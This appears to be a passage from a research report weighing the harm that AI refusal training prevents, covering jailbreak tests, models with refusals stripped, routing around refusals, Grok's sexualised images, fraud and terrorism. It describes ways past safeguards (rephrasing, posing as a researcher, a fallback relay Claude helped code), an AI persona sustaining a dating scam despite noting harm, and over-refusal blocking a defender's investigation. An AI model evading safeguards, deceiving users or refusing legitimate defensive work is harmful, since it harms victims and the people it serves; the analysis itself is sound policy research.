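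CAISI first sent 30 cyber requests with clearly malicious or unauthorised purposes to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks, and even with the most effective one, the model complied with only a low percentage of the requests.

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, by contrast, the most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American comparison models answered 8%. DeepSeek and Z.ai are different companies, and the two assessments may not have used the same requests, so the difference doesn't establish a trend for Chinese models. In the July assessment, CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested. But GLM-5.2's result shows that a Chinese developer of open-weight models can now get close to what only the American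 models had achieved ten months earlier.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks, each up to 300 messages long, that required it to develop a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). The model never refused. CAISI concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive cyber work when nothing in the request is overtly malicious.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on the user. The tasks come from a public benchmark that uses known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Security researchers write exploits for such flaws to show that the flaws are serious, so a model that refused would be less useful to them. CAISI chose overtly malicious wording for the other 30 requests because so many cyber tasks are dual-use.

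The biology results are similar but harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. Some or all of the gap with the American models could come from classifiers rather than from Z.ai training its model less thoroughly. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards switched on, including subject-specific classifiers where the developer had set them up. It tested GLM-5.2 without any safeguards, as someone who downloads it would run it. The other Chinese models also ran without added safeguards, so comparing GLM-5.2 with them is a fairer test of training.

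Together with the October figures, this is fairly strong evidence that refusal training for overtly harmful requests has spread to developers in several countries with very different budgets. Their models usually refuse when a user states a harmful aim, but often answer when the aim is unstated or sounds legitimate.

Public training data may have contributed to this pattern. For example, training on the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that look dangerous rewards a model for taking an innocent purpose at face value. Some developers may also have decided that models should answer dual-use requests, and testing the finished model can't show whether its answers reflect that choice or a gap in training.

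Hosted products don't necessarily do better. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online abuse, tested popular chatbots with questions about planning violent attacks. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that Perplexity assisted in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude discouraged violence in 76%. Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 for refusing in the October run, though that run tested a different model with different questions. Either test alone would give a misleading impression of Meta's safety work.

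### Over-refusal

Over-refusal, the f in the cost formula M × f × c, means declining a legitimate request. Testers measure it with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, published in 2023, contains 250 of these, and Llama 2's largest chat model refused more than a third of them outright. That result is old, and developers have since worked hard to reduce such refusals.

The problem hasn't gone away. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. When Hugging Face tried to investigate using advanced closed models, the models refused because they misclassified the investigation as an attack. Its staff used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning and society, gave CBS News this example in response to Tech Against Terrorism's report, and argued that "abliterated"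 doesn't necessarily mean "harmful". Hugging Face has an interest in this argument because it hosts many models with their refusals removed, but the incident is a clear case of refusals hindering a defender.

Neither Tech Against Terrorism's score nor CAISI's safeguard tests count refusals of harmless requests. Tech Against Terrorism's score measures how consistently a model refuses, so a model that refused every request on any subject would get full marks. A developer that trained only to improve the score could make its product worse without the test detecting it. Testers can fix this by also asking legitimate questions on the same topics and publishing both results.

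How much over-refusal is worth accepting depends on the topic. With the worked example's invented inputs, refusing one mass-casualty attacker prevents an average of $20 million in harm (s × u × L), and refusing a legitimate user costs $5. A stricter rule is therefore worthwhile if it refuses at least one such attacker for every 4 million legitimate users it refuses. If s is 0.0005 instead of 0.02, the threshold is one attacker per 100,000 legitimate users. For fraud, s × u × L is $5, so the rule has to refuse at least one fraudster for every legitimate user it refuses.

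So strict refusals make sense on narrow, highly dangerous subjects that few people ask about for good reasons, and much less sense on common topics such as writing a persuasive email. But the $5 is an average, and blocking one analyst during a break-in, as at Hugging Face, could cost far more.

### What single questions miss

Tech Against Terrorism calls its pilot a deliberately conservative floor. The pilot's testers asked each question once, in English, and accepted the first answer. Real users ask again, and r falls with each rewording they try. They may also need more than one answer, which raises r. If a model has a 16.9% chance of answering each question, and the chances are independent, a person who needs five particular answers gets all five about once in 7,000 attempts. The true chance is higher, because a model that answers one question about a weapon will probably answer the next.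 r depends heavily on how much higher, which a test of single questions can't measure.

Testing in one language hides variation too. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) tested 39 models on matched sets of 15,000 prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and found significant inconsistencies between languages. All five are major European languages with plenty of training text. Refusals trained mostly on English examples may hold up less well in a language with far less text, and an English-language test of terrorism-related requests can't detect that.

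Some harm also builds up across a conversation in which no single answer looks alarming. For example, a chatbot could help radicalise a lonely user over several weeks without giving an instruction that a grader would mark as dangerous. ENTER.CO reports that in the October run some models that refused to discuss mass attacks did badly on radicalisation even in single questions. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark for whole conversations, which the group is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation.

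CAISI's exploit tasks, which run for hundreds of messages, are closer to how people now use AI agents. CAISI also treats its safeguard results as a lower bound, because it tested only what users can get by prompting and did not remove the models' refusals, as anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can do.

Both organisations are right that their tests understate how often someone can get an answer, but that doesn't mean the tests understate how much the answers help. The organisation behind the October benchmark says the test measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. A complete answer may be wrong, or its reader may lack the materials and skill to use it.

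## Finding out what refused users do next

Even a complete and accurate answer does extra harm only if the user couldn't have got the same help another way. A refused user can give up, rephrase the request, or go elsewhere, such as to another model, a library or a forum. In the estimate of harm prevented, successful rephrasing lowers r, and finding the same help elsewhere lowers s.

There is little evidence on how often refused users rephrase, give up, or switch to another model, mostly because each provider has only its own records. A provider can see a user rephrase, since that usually happens in the same account. But it can't tell a user who gave up from one who switched, because both stop asking.

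Tests don't fill the gap either, because most of them stop at the first answer. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on the July pilot, asserts that ordinary users escalate within minutes of a refusal, which is plausible but not measured. Researchers could measure what ordinary people do by giving volunteers a harmless task, setting the assistant to decline it, and watching each person for the next hour. The study would probably miss people planning murder, since they are unlikely to volunteer.

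There are at least some detailed cases of what determined actors do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests. Its members hid the software's purpose, split the work across many sessions, and eventually test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. They had also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

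These people rephrased their requests while preparing to go elsewhere, but we can't tell from this case how common that is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. A report like this would never include someone who gave up after one refusal.

Bengio and colleagues point out that many users, unlike a motivated few, lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. Skill and incentive are worth separating, because once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else needs only the incentive to look for it.

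### Why diffusion stops casual users first

Suppose 90% of the available models refuse a particular request. Someone who tries ten models is refused by all of them 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). For someone who tries thirty, the figure is 4%. This assumes that refusals are independent, meaning that one model's refusal doesn't change the chance that the next will refuse.

How many models people try depends on how easily they give up. Let q be the share of models that refuse, and g the chance that a user gives up after each refusal. The user gets an answer on the first try with chance 1 − q, reaches a second try with chance q(1 − g), and so on. With an unlimited supply of models, the chance of ever getting an answer is

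(1 − q) / (1 − q(1 − g))

| Share of models that refuse | User gives up after 1 in 2 refusals | After 1 in 10 | After 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 53% | 92% |
| 99% | 2% | 9% | 50% |

When the share of refusing models rises from 50% to 90%, the most casual user's chance of getting an answer falls from 67% to 18%, while the most persistent user's chance barely changes. The persistent user's chance falls a lot only when the share rises from 90% to 99%. A campaign to spread refusal training could therefore look useless against persistent users until it reached the last few developers, if it ever could.

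Real refusals are correlated, though. Developers train on the same public datasets, filter with the same guard models and sometimes start from each other's weights, so their models tend to refuse the same requests and miss the same ones. Suppose 80% of harmful requests look obviously harmful and each model refuses them 99% of the time, while the other 20% look more innocent and each model refuses them only 54% of the time. The average refusal rate is still 90%, but someone who tries a randomly chosen request on ten models is refused by all of them 72% of the time, compared with 35% if refusals were independent. With thirty models, the figures are 59% and 4%.

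This is good news for crude requests, which nearly every model refuses. But all ten models refuse an innocent-looking request only about once in 500 times, and users can choose how their requests look. In the October benchmark, just claiming to be a safety researcher raised the share of usable answers almost ninefold. Correlation between models' refusals therefore makes it less useful for a refused user to try more models and more useful to rephrase.

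### What one stripped model does to the arithmetic

If models refuse independently, the chance that all of them refuse is the product of their separate chances of refusing. A single model that never refuses makes that product zero, however many careful developers trained the others. Anyone with modest hardware can cheaply remove the refusals from a model whose weights they can download.

Models stripped of their refusal training still refuse some requests. In tests reported in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), modified copies complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified models. At that rate, three stripped models would all refuse the same request less than 2% of the time if their refusals were independent. For someone who knows that such models exist and can run one, it hardly matters how many other developers have adopted refusal training.

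The quality of the stripped model still matters a great deal. The formula treats help elsewhere as either equivalent or absent, but most substitutes fall in between. If the refused model would have raised an attacker's chance of success by u, and the substitute raises it by a smaller amount u′, refusal still lowers that chance by u − u′. This is equivalent to setting s to 1 − u′/u. In the worked example, refusal training prevents more harm from mass-casualty attacks than from fraud once s passes about 0.0013. If every refused attacker finds a stripped model that is 5% less useful, s is 0.05, far above that threshold.

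This helps hosted models much more than open-weight ones. Someone refused by the best hosted model has to use something weaker, since open-weight models lag the leading closed ones, though by less than a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Someone refused by an open-weight model can download a copy of the same model with the refusals removed, so u′ is nearly equal to u, apart from any capability lost in removing them. The gap between closed and open-weight models may also not matter for a particular attack, if last year's model already provides everything the attacker needs.

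### A platform that routed around refusals

The same Anthropic report documents substitution directly. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to alter how chikungunya spreads and evades the immune system. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain for weeks. Such research can lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

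Anthropic found that such requests normally came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States and used a service that kept no record of the content. Its developers knew the scientists disliked having requests blocked, so they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests that Claude would refuse.

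Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The developers then changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models. They also wrote an automated test that sent the service prompts Claude normally rejects and failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had described to it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, with Claude editing write-ups that emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost.

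This is strong evidence that substitution happens and that it can take the user almost no effort. The software found another model for the scientists, who may not have noticed a refusal. In the table above, g is close to zero for such a user. Building the fallback took some engineering, but the developers had to do it only once for dozens of customers.

The case also gives some support to spreading refusal training. The operator's fallback worked because a competitor's model answered the requests Claude refused. If every available hosted model had refused them too, the operator would have had to run a model stripped of its refusal training, which would have cost more and might have given worse answers. Blocked users sometimes settle for weaker models. A bird flu researcher in the same report kept using Anthropic's weakest models after the company's classifiers blocked the stronger ones.

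We can infer only a limited amount from this case about refusal training and attackers. A classifier blocked the grant request, although the developers built the fallback for anything Claude would refuse. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) nonetheless describes all five of the report's biology cases as attempted "malicious activity". A virologist with colleagues, a budget and a commercial supplier also has far more ways round a refusal than a lone novice, so the case is a poor guide to what the novice would do.

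### Counting the stripped copies

Published counts of stripped models on Hugging Face vary widely. CBS News reports that Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories (project pages with files to download) that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards in late September 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) gives a count of more than 6,500 for July. The number is very unlikely to have quadrupled in two months. The lower count covers models with one of a few tags (labels that uploaders choose), while the higher one covers any repository that advertises missing safeguards, presumably including many without those tags.

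Repackaging inflates the larger counts too. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. They used a language model to sort the 17,727 results, and it discarded 5,367 as false positives. Of the remaining 12,360, only 3,471 were original stripped models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of these, made to run on ordinary computers, and the rest were harmful datasets or blends of several models.

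If the 29,000 repositories break down in the same way, about 5,700 of them are original stripped models. Uploaders were adding about 338 originals a month by early 2026, and at that rate the 3,471 in early March would also have grown to about 5,700 by late September. Both estimates are rough, and nobody checked the language model's sorting by hand, but the number of distinct stripped models is probably much closer to 6,000 than to 29,000. Many of these are versions of the same few model families.

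An attacker needs only one good stripped model, so how soon one appears matters more than how many there are. Infobae's *Un informe revela que solo 2 de 134 modelos de IA superaron* (2026) reports that the average time between a model's release and the appearance of a stripped version fell from more than 24 days in 2024 to less than three. Over the summer, Tech Against Terrorism found builds advertised as a stripped Alibaba model within a day of the original's release, and ran one on a laptop. Automation explains much of the change. Garcia and colleagues find that uploaders produced about 89 original stripped models a month until November 2025, when a tool that automated the work came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards.

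The developer's refusal training now keeps an unrestricted version of a popular open-weight model out of circulation for about three days. The training still affects everyone who uses the original, which may be many people, but anyone who wants the unrestricted version can get it.

Removing the copies is slow. Uploaders repackage each original 2.4 times on average, often under separate accounts. One account that had published 936 compressed copies has disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues report that the copies still circulate. In early October, Hugging Face took down a model that its creator had marketed for offensive cyber work, but Stokel-Walker found that the creator still had several other models on the site.

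### Downloads and actual use

A large supply of stripped models doesn't show that people use them for harm. Download figures are a little more informative. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of these models in cybercrime, lists 11,598 of them with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. One person or automated system can download the same file many times, so this isn't a count of users. Downloads are concentrated among both models and providers. The tenth most popular model had about 2.6 million, so the top ten had at least 14% of the total. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* finds that the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads.

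It's easier to see what people build with stripped models. On GitHub, the main site for sharing software code, Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 projects that use or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37% and cybersecurity tools 16%. The researchers classed a quarter of all the projects as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for things like hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous. So there is real demand for stripped models, mostly for purposes other than violence, and at least some of it is criminal.

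There is much less evidence about terrorists. Tech Against Terrorism told CBS News that it had found no use of the models by terrorists or extremist groups, except for one extremist chatbot. According to LBC, a self-identified Nazi made that chatbot by stripping a model and giving it a persona, then sold access for $14.88, a number with neo-Nazi meaning. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, notes that Islamic State and Boko Haram have promoted AI for propaganda, attack planning and the design of explosives, but this doesn't show that they use stripped models. A group that can get what it needs from an ordinary chatbot by claiming to be a researcher has no reason to use a stripped one.

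A model with its refusal training removed leaves no log with any provider when it runs on a private laptop, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that such use is rare. But police search the computers of people they arrest, and if plotters commonly used these models, some cases would probably have become known.

### Do small obstacles stop dangerous people?

Small obstacles stop many people, including some dangerous ones. The best-known evidence comes from suicide prevention. When Britain replaced poisonous coal gas with natural gas in the 1960s and 1970s, suicides by gas almost disappeared and total suicides fell by about a third. Other methods remained available, but many people didn't switch to them. If would-be attackers behave even slightly like this, a refusal could save lives even though they could download a model with its refusal training removed.

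Some of the data on stripped models supports the same conclusion. Garcia and colleagues find that new GitHub projects using them rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The acceleration began in mid-2025, months before automated stripping increased the supply, and coincided with the growth of a service that lets people install a model with a single command. That service is mentioned by 43% of the projects, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The number of people who strip models also rose, from about 640 to more than 1,055, after the automated tool appeared, although the newcomers could have learned the older methods before then.

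This is suggestive but well short of proof. The timing might be a coincidence, and programmers who publish their projects aren't a sample of would-be attackers. But it fits a remark in Stokel-Walker by Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, that criminals could strip models themselves but this is different from making stripped models available to everyone. Tech Against Terrorism relies on the same reasoning when it asks companies to keep stripped copies out of search results and app stores and to verify the identity of anyone who wants one, according to The National. These measures would make the copies harder to stumble upon but wouldn't eliminate them.

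Friction does little, however, if users can easily find a convenient substitute, as they can for some everyday harms. *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) reports a June 2026 test in which AI Forensics asked each of the nine models behind Hugging Face's most prominent image-editing apps, in one plain sentence, to undress the person in an AI-generated picture. Seven did. A casual user refused by a mainstream chatbot wouldn't need any skill to get the same result from one of those seven.

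Friction has a different weakness against catastrophic misuse. Building a biological weapon involves many obstacles much larger than a refusal, so someone who quits after one refusal would probably have quit at a later obstacle even with the model's help. In the estimate, people with a high s therefore tend to have a low u.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 60 of 100 would-be attackers quit after a refusal, and a model's help would have raised each one's chance of success by one in a million. The other 40 find help elsewhere, which raises each one's chance by one in a thousand. The refusals stop 60% of the people but remove about 0.15% of the added risk. Now suppose one of the 60 is a trained microbiologist in a personal crisis, who could gain as much from the model as any of the 40 who persist but would lose the motive within a month. The refusals then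 remove about 2.6% of the added risk, nearly all of it from that one person.

So the argument that friction reduces catastrophic risk depends on people who are both capable and impulsive. They are surely rare, since becoming capable takes years of patient training. But someone patient enough to build a career can still act impulsively on a grievance, and there is no good estimate of how many such people there are.

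Where refused users go next also matters. Anthropic learned of the missile cell and the chikungunya project because the people involved were using Claude, so it could ban them and alert governments. If a refusal sends someone to a private computer running a model with its refusals removed, nobody is watching. A refusal from a provider that monitors its accounts can therefore deprive investigators of a lead, though it can also give them one, as the blocked grant application did. A downloaded model gives them no such lead, whether or not it refuses.

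## Estimating the effect on everyday harms and conventional violence

No study appears to have isolated the effect of spreading refusal training on fraud, sexual images made without consent, self-harm or harassment. Such a study would compare similar developers that did and didn't adopt the training, counting their users' victims before and after. The closest evidence is a few cases where a popular product lacked refusals, or changed them, and someone counted the results. The best of these involve images, because people post images in public, while scam scripts and conversations about suicide stay private.

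### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok has a public account on X, so a user could reply to a woman's photo with a one-line request and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Requests rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. X restricted the account's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January. Within a week it announced that the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing.

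Three groups measured parts of this. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used an analytics company's data to count the images that the account posted. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) draws on 20,000 of the account's images, collected without filtering for content. For Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters gave the separate Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other, asked it to sexualise the photos, and told it that the people shown hadn't consented.

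| Dates | What was counted | Result | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | All images posted by Grok's X account | 311,762 | Conger and colleagues |
| 31 December – 8 January | The same | More than 4.4 million | Conger and colleagues |
| 25 December – 1 January | Share of sampled images showing people in minimal clothing | 53% | AI Forensics |
| 13–14 January | The same | Under 10% | AI Forensics |
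| 14–16 January | Reporters' requests that the chatbot fulfilled | 45 of 55 | Reuters |
| 27–28 January | The same | 29 of 43 | Reuters |

The fourteenfold jump in images came from increased attention, not from looser restrictions on the model. Grok was already undressing people in images when the surge began, as the 53% figure shows. In the estimate, N (the number of attempts) rose sharply while r (the chance of a refusal) stayed near zero.

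Conger and colleagues conservatively estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. From a random sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated the share at 65%, or just over three million, including images of men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the center didn't look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a description.

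Tools for undressing people in photos existed long before this, yet MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, held only 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because videos take more work than images, but it suggests that most people who joined in on X would never have sought out a specialist tool. They were following a fad, and a refusal would probably have stopped them. Even if half of them had found another tool, refusals would have prevented around 900,000 sexualised images of women in nine days.

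Refusals are harder to credit with the decline that followed. The share of images showing minimal clothing had already fallen below 10% when X announced its ban on such edits. By then X had introduced the paywall, several governments had opened investigations, and the fad may have been fading anyway. X may also have changed the model or its filters without saying so. According to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026), the company described the January ban as "technological measures", which could mean retraining or a filter.

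The chatbot kept complying with requests made in private. Its compliance rate fell from 82% to 67% between the reporters' two batches of requests, but the samples were so small that the drop could easily be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't tell what caused it. The reporters also sent the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which declined every one. This comparison is the closest thing available to a test of diffusion, because three companies' products refused requests that a fourth company's product usually fulfilled, though some of those refusals may have come from filters rather than training.

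Counting images doesn't measure harm to people, and official counts of harm are very small. Australia's online safety regulator saw reports about Grok rise "from almost none to several", according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Many victims never learn that a picture exists, or don't report it. A count of the people depicted would be more useful. AI Forensics found more than 350 public figures in its sample, but there seems to be no count of private individuals.

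### People who make sexual fakes regularly

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts, starting on 27 January 2026, from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people post photos and ask others to make fakes from them. They identified 24,105 sexual fakes. Open models dominated, with the Stable Diffusion family accounting for a little over 42% of the images and a video model called Wan for two-thirds of the videos. A small group of regulars made much of the material, and the most prolific made 780 items.

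About 56% of the fakes showed people who weren't celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The gap is partly because earlier researchers looked at MrDeepfakes, which allowed only fakes of celebrities. But people posting requests on the board now mostly want pictures of people who aren't famous, often from their own social circles.

Refusal training has little effect on this group. An image generator like Stable Diffusion doesn't hold a conversation, so its developer can't train it to refuse as a chatbot does. Developers usually add filters and remove sexual images from the training data, but people who run the model themselves can switch off the filters, and others can undo the removal with further training. Someone refused by a chatbot can also get the picture from a stranger on the board without learning how to do any of this. Cui and colleagues began collecting data after X's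 restrictions, so they can't show whether any of the people asking for pictures had come from Grok.

We have better evidence on what these communities do when they lose a site. In spring 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, and within a week MrDeepfakes shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites for 48 weeks around these events. They used a method called synthetic control to predict deepfake activity without the law and the closure, based on activity in the sites' other pornographic sections. Actual deepfake activity stayed at or above the prediction on all three sites and rose for a sustained period.

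This shows that some activity moved to other sites, but not how much. The study counts the gains at the three surviving sites without subtracting the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed, so total activity could still have fallen. On one site, the rise also began before the law passed.

The sharing site Civitai's ban on models of real people supports the same conclusion. Before the ban, *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 downloadable models there labelled as depicting a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reporting that about 5,000 of the banned models moved to Hugging Face. If the counts are comparable, about 15% reappeared there, so the ban reduced what a newcomer can easily find.

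So s, the chance that a refused user finds no equivalent help, is probably high for people who joined the Grok fad and close to zero for the regulars on 4chan. The Grok users made far more images, but the regulars may do more harm per victim because they make explicit videos of people someone deliberately chose.

### Fraud

Chatbots usually refuse open requests for a scam email, but larger operations have little reason to ask openly. Anthropic describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised as fully human, on which roughly three in four profiles were personas played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages. Customers paid to refill a quota that messages and matches used up. The studio also hired real people for live video calls to reassure suspicious customers.

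Refusals did not stop the studio. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude could not see the charging or the deception from inside a conversation. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that investigators sampled. In a few of them, it noted the harm in its reasoning but continued, including when a customer disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

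The worked example gave fraud an r of 0.8, which is reasonable for people who ask openly, but r was close to zero for this studio. If r were 0.01 across all the fraud in the example, the harm prevented would fall from $4 million a year to $50,000. How much fraud refusals prevent therefore depends mostly on how much of it amateurs commit, and there is no reliable figure for that. Refusing amateurs' requests also prevents less fraud than it might seem to, because people could write passable scam emails before chatbots existed.

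A developer could train a model to drop a persona when the user is in distress, with little disruption to legitimate companion apps. This would have protected some of the most vulnerable customers but would not have stopped the scheme. Account bans and cooperation with other AI companies did more, because they targeted the whole studio rather than individual messages that looked innocent.

The outcome to measure is money lost, but Anthropic reports how many people were reached and not how much they lost. Police and bank statistics can't easily provide that figure, because victims who believe they were talking to a person won't mention AI when they complain.

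### Self-harm

Most people who raise suicide with a chatbot are in distress and aren't trying to defeat its safeguards. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Along with this estimate, OpenAI published a before-and-after comparison of its model, which it had revised with advice from clinicians. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that the share of answers meeting a standard OpenAI wrote rose from 77% to 91%. The comparison doesn't measure whether fewer people hurt themselves.

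The quality of copied refusal training matters most for self-harm. In these conversations, OpenAI wants the model to withhold information about methods but keep talking and direct the person to help, rather than simply refuse. A developer that copies refusal training from a public dataset full of apologetic refusals may get a model that ends the conversation, which could be worse for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

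OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safety training can become less reliable in long conversations, where a lonely person is most likely to confide. Refusing to describe a suicide method may also prevent little by itself, because the information is available elsewhere. But delay can save lives in a suicidal crisis, as the coal gas example suggests, and not encouraging the person may matter more than withholding facts.

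Any effect on deaths would be hard to detect. In a country with 10,000 suicides a year, chance alone moves the total by about 100 from one year to the next. Safer chatbots could prevent 50 deaths a year there without causing a detectable change in national statistics.

### Harassment

Anyone can write an insult, so a chatbot adds little to a single abusive message. It adds more when it makes pictures, as Grok did, or when it lets one person do the work of many. AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post, and that 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men. In response to reporters' first batch of requests, Grok made 45 images, 17 of them after the reporters had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person.

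Organised harassers behave more like the missile cell in Yemen than like Grok's users. Anthropic describes accounts linked to Chinese local security bodies that used Claude to monitor dissidents and people with grievances. When Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, the user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring. In another operation, aimed at Uyghurs in Syria, Claude refused to create fake personas on a large scale but helped draft recruitment messages.

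Harassment is also the hardest of these harms to count. Surveys and complaints to platforms mostly cover abuse that involves no AI, and a victim usually can't tell whether a model wrote a message.

### Harm to people and embarrassment to the developer

Refusals also protect the company that trains them, and it is easy to mistake this for harm prevented. Suppose each harmful answer costs the developer an average of e in bad press, lost customers and investigations. The training then saves the developer

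N × r × e

Neither s nor u (the uplift) appears in this formula. If a user who was refused gets the same picture from a competitor a minute later, the victim is no better off, but the developer still avoids the whole cost.

The Grok case shows that a developer can ease government pressure without ending the misuse. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and the British, Indian and other governments opened investigations. After X restricted the public account, Britain's regulator called the change "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks. At the time, the private chatbot was still fulfilling most of the reporters' requests. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that WIRED had found sexualised fakes of prominent women still on the service.

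Public pictures do more damage than private ones, so the officials had some reason to react as they did. Pressure on a company's reputation can also work, as when X acted within two weeks of the surge. This pressure probably explains part of why refusal training spreads, because a developer gains from the training even when the public doesn't. But it encourages developers to refuse the requests that would look worst in a screenshot, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

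In the Breaking Defense opinion piece *Overlooking the obvious*, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, applies the same reasoning to terrorism. He warns that a major attack planned with AI could bring heavy-handed regulation on the whole industry. He argues that AI companies have focused on weapons of mass destruction and neglected guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people a year in terrorist attacks.

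### Deaths linked to AI in conventional attacks

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of real plots and attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. In July 2026 it contained more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. This is the most direct count of harm for any kind of violence in the estimate, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the deaths.

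According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, investigators reportedly allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosive devices from both YouTube and ChatGPT. Nobody can tell from this whether the bombing would have failed without ChatGPT, because the suspect might have managed with the videos alone.

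The relevant quantity is the share of deaths that wouldn't have happened without the model. With p as the chance of success without its help, that share is

u / (p + u)

Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of success without AI and 25% with it. One-fifth of the deaths in successful attacks are then due to the model, or 14 out of 70. If stronger refusals had denied answers to half of these attackers, and half of those refused had found nothing equivalent elsewhere, the refusals would have saved three or four lives. These inputs are invented, and with a larger uplift the number of lives saved could be several times higher.

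The tracker also leaves out anyone who gave up after a refusal. Some of the best-known cases involve ChatGPT, which already had refusal training, so they show only what the training failed to stop. Cases found through arrests and prosecutions also tend to involve events from months or years earlier, often with older models. The true number could be well above 30, but that wouldn't establish how many deaths the models caused.

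How much an AI model could help an attacker is disputed. Brobst compares the Boston Marathon bombing, which he counts as killing five people, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. A model can provide some of each, but it can't provide the army training that the Oklahoma City bomber had. Brobst also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. But the Paris attackers were a team backed by the Islamic State, so information was far from the only difference.

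CSIS accepts that untrained attackers often fail, but blames much of this on stress, inexperience and poor organisation, which AI can't remove. It expects AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent. CSIS and Brobst disagree about why attacks fail. If most fail because the attacker lacked a piece of information, u is large and refusals matter, whereas u is small if most fail because the attacker panicked or got caught buying materials. A study of failed plots could help settle this without access to AI companies' records.

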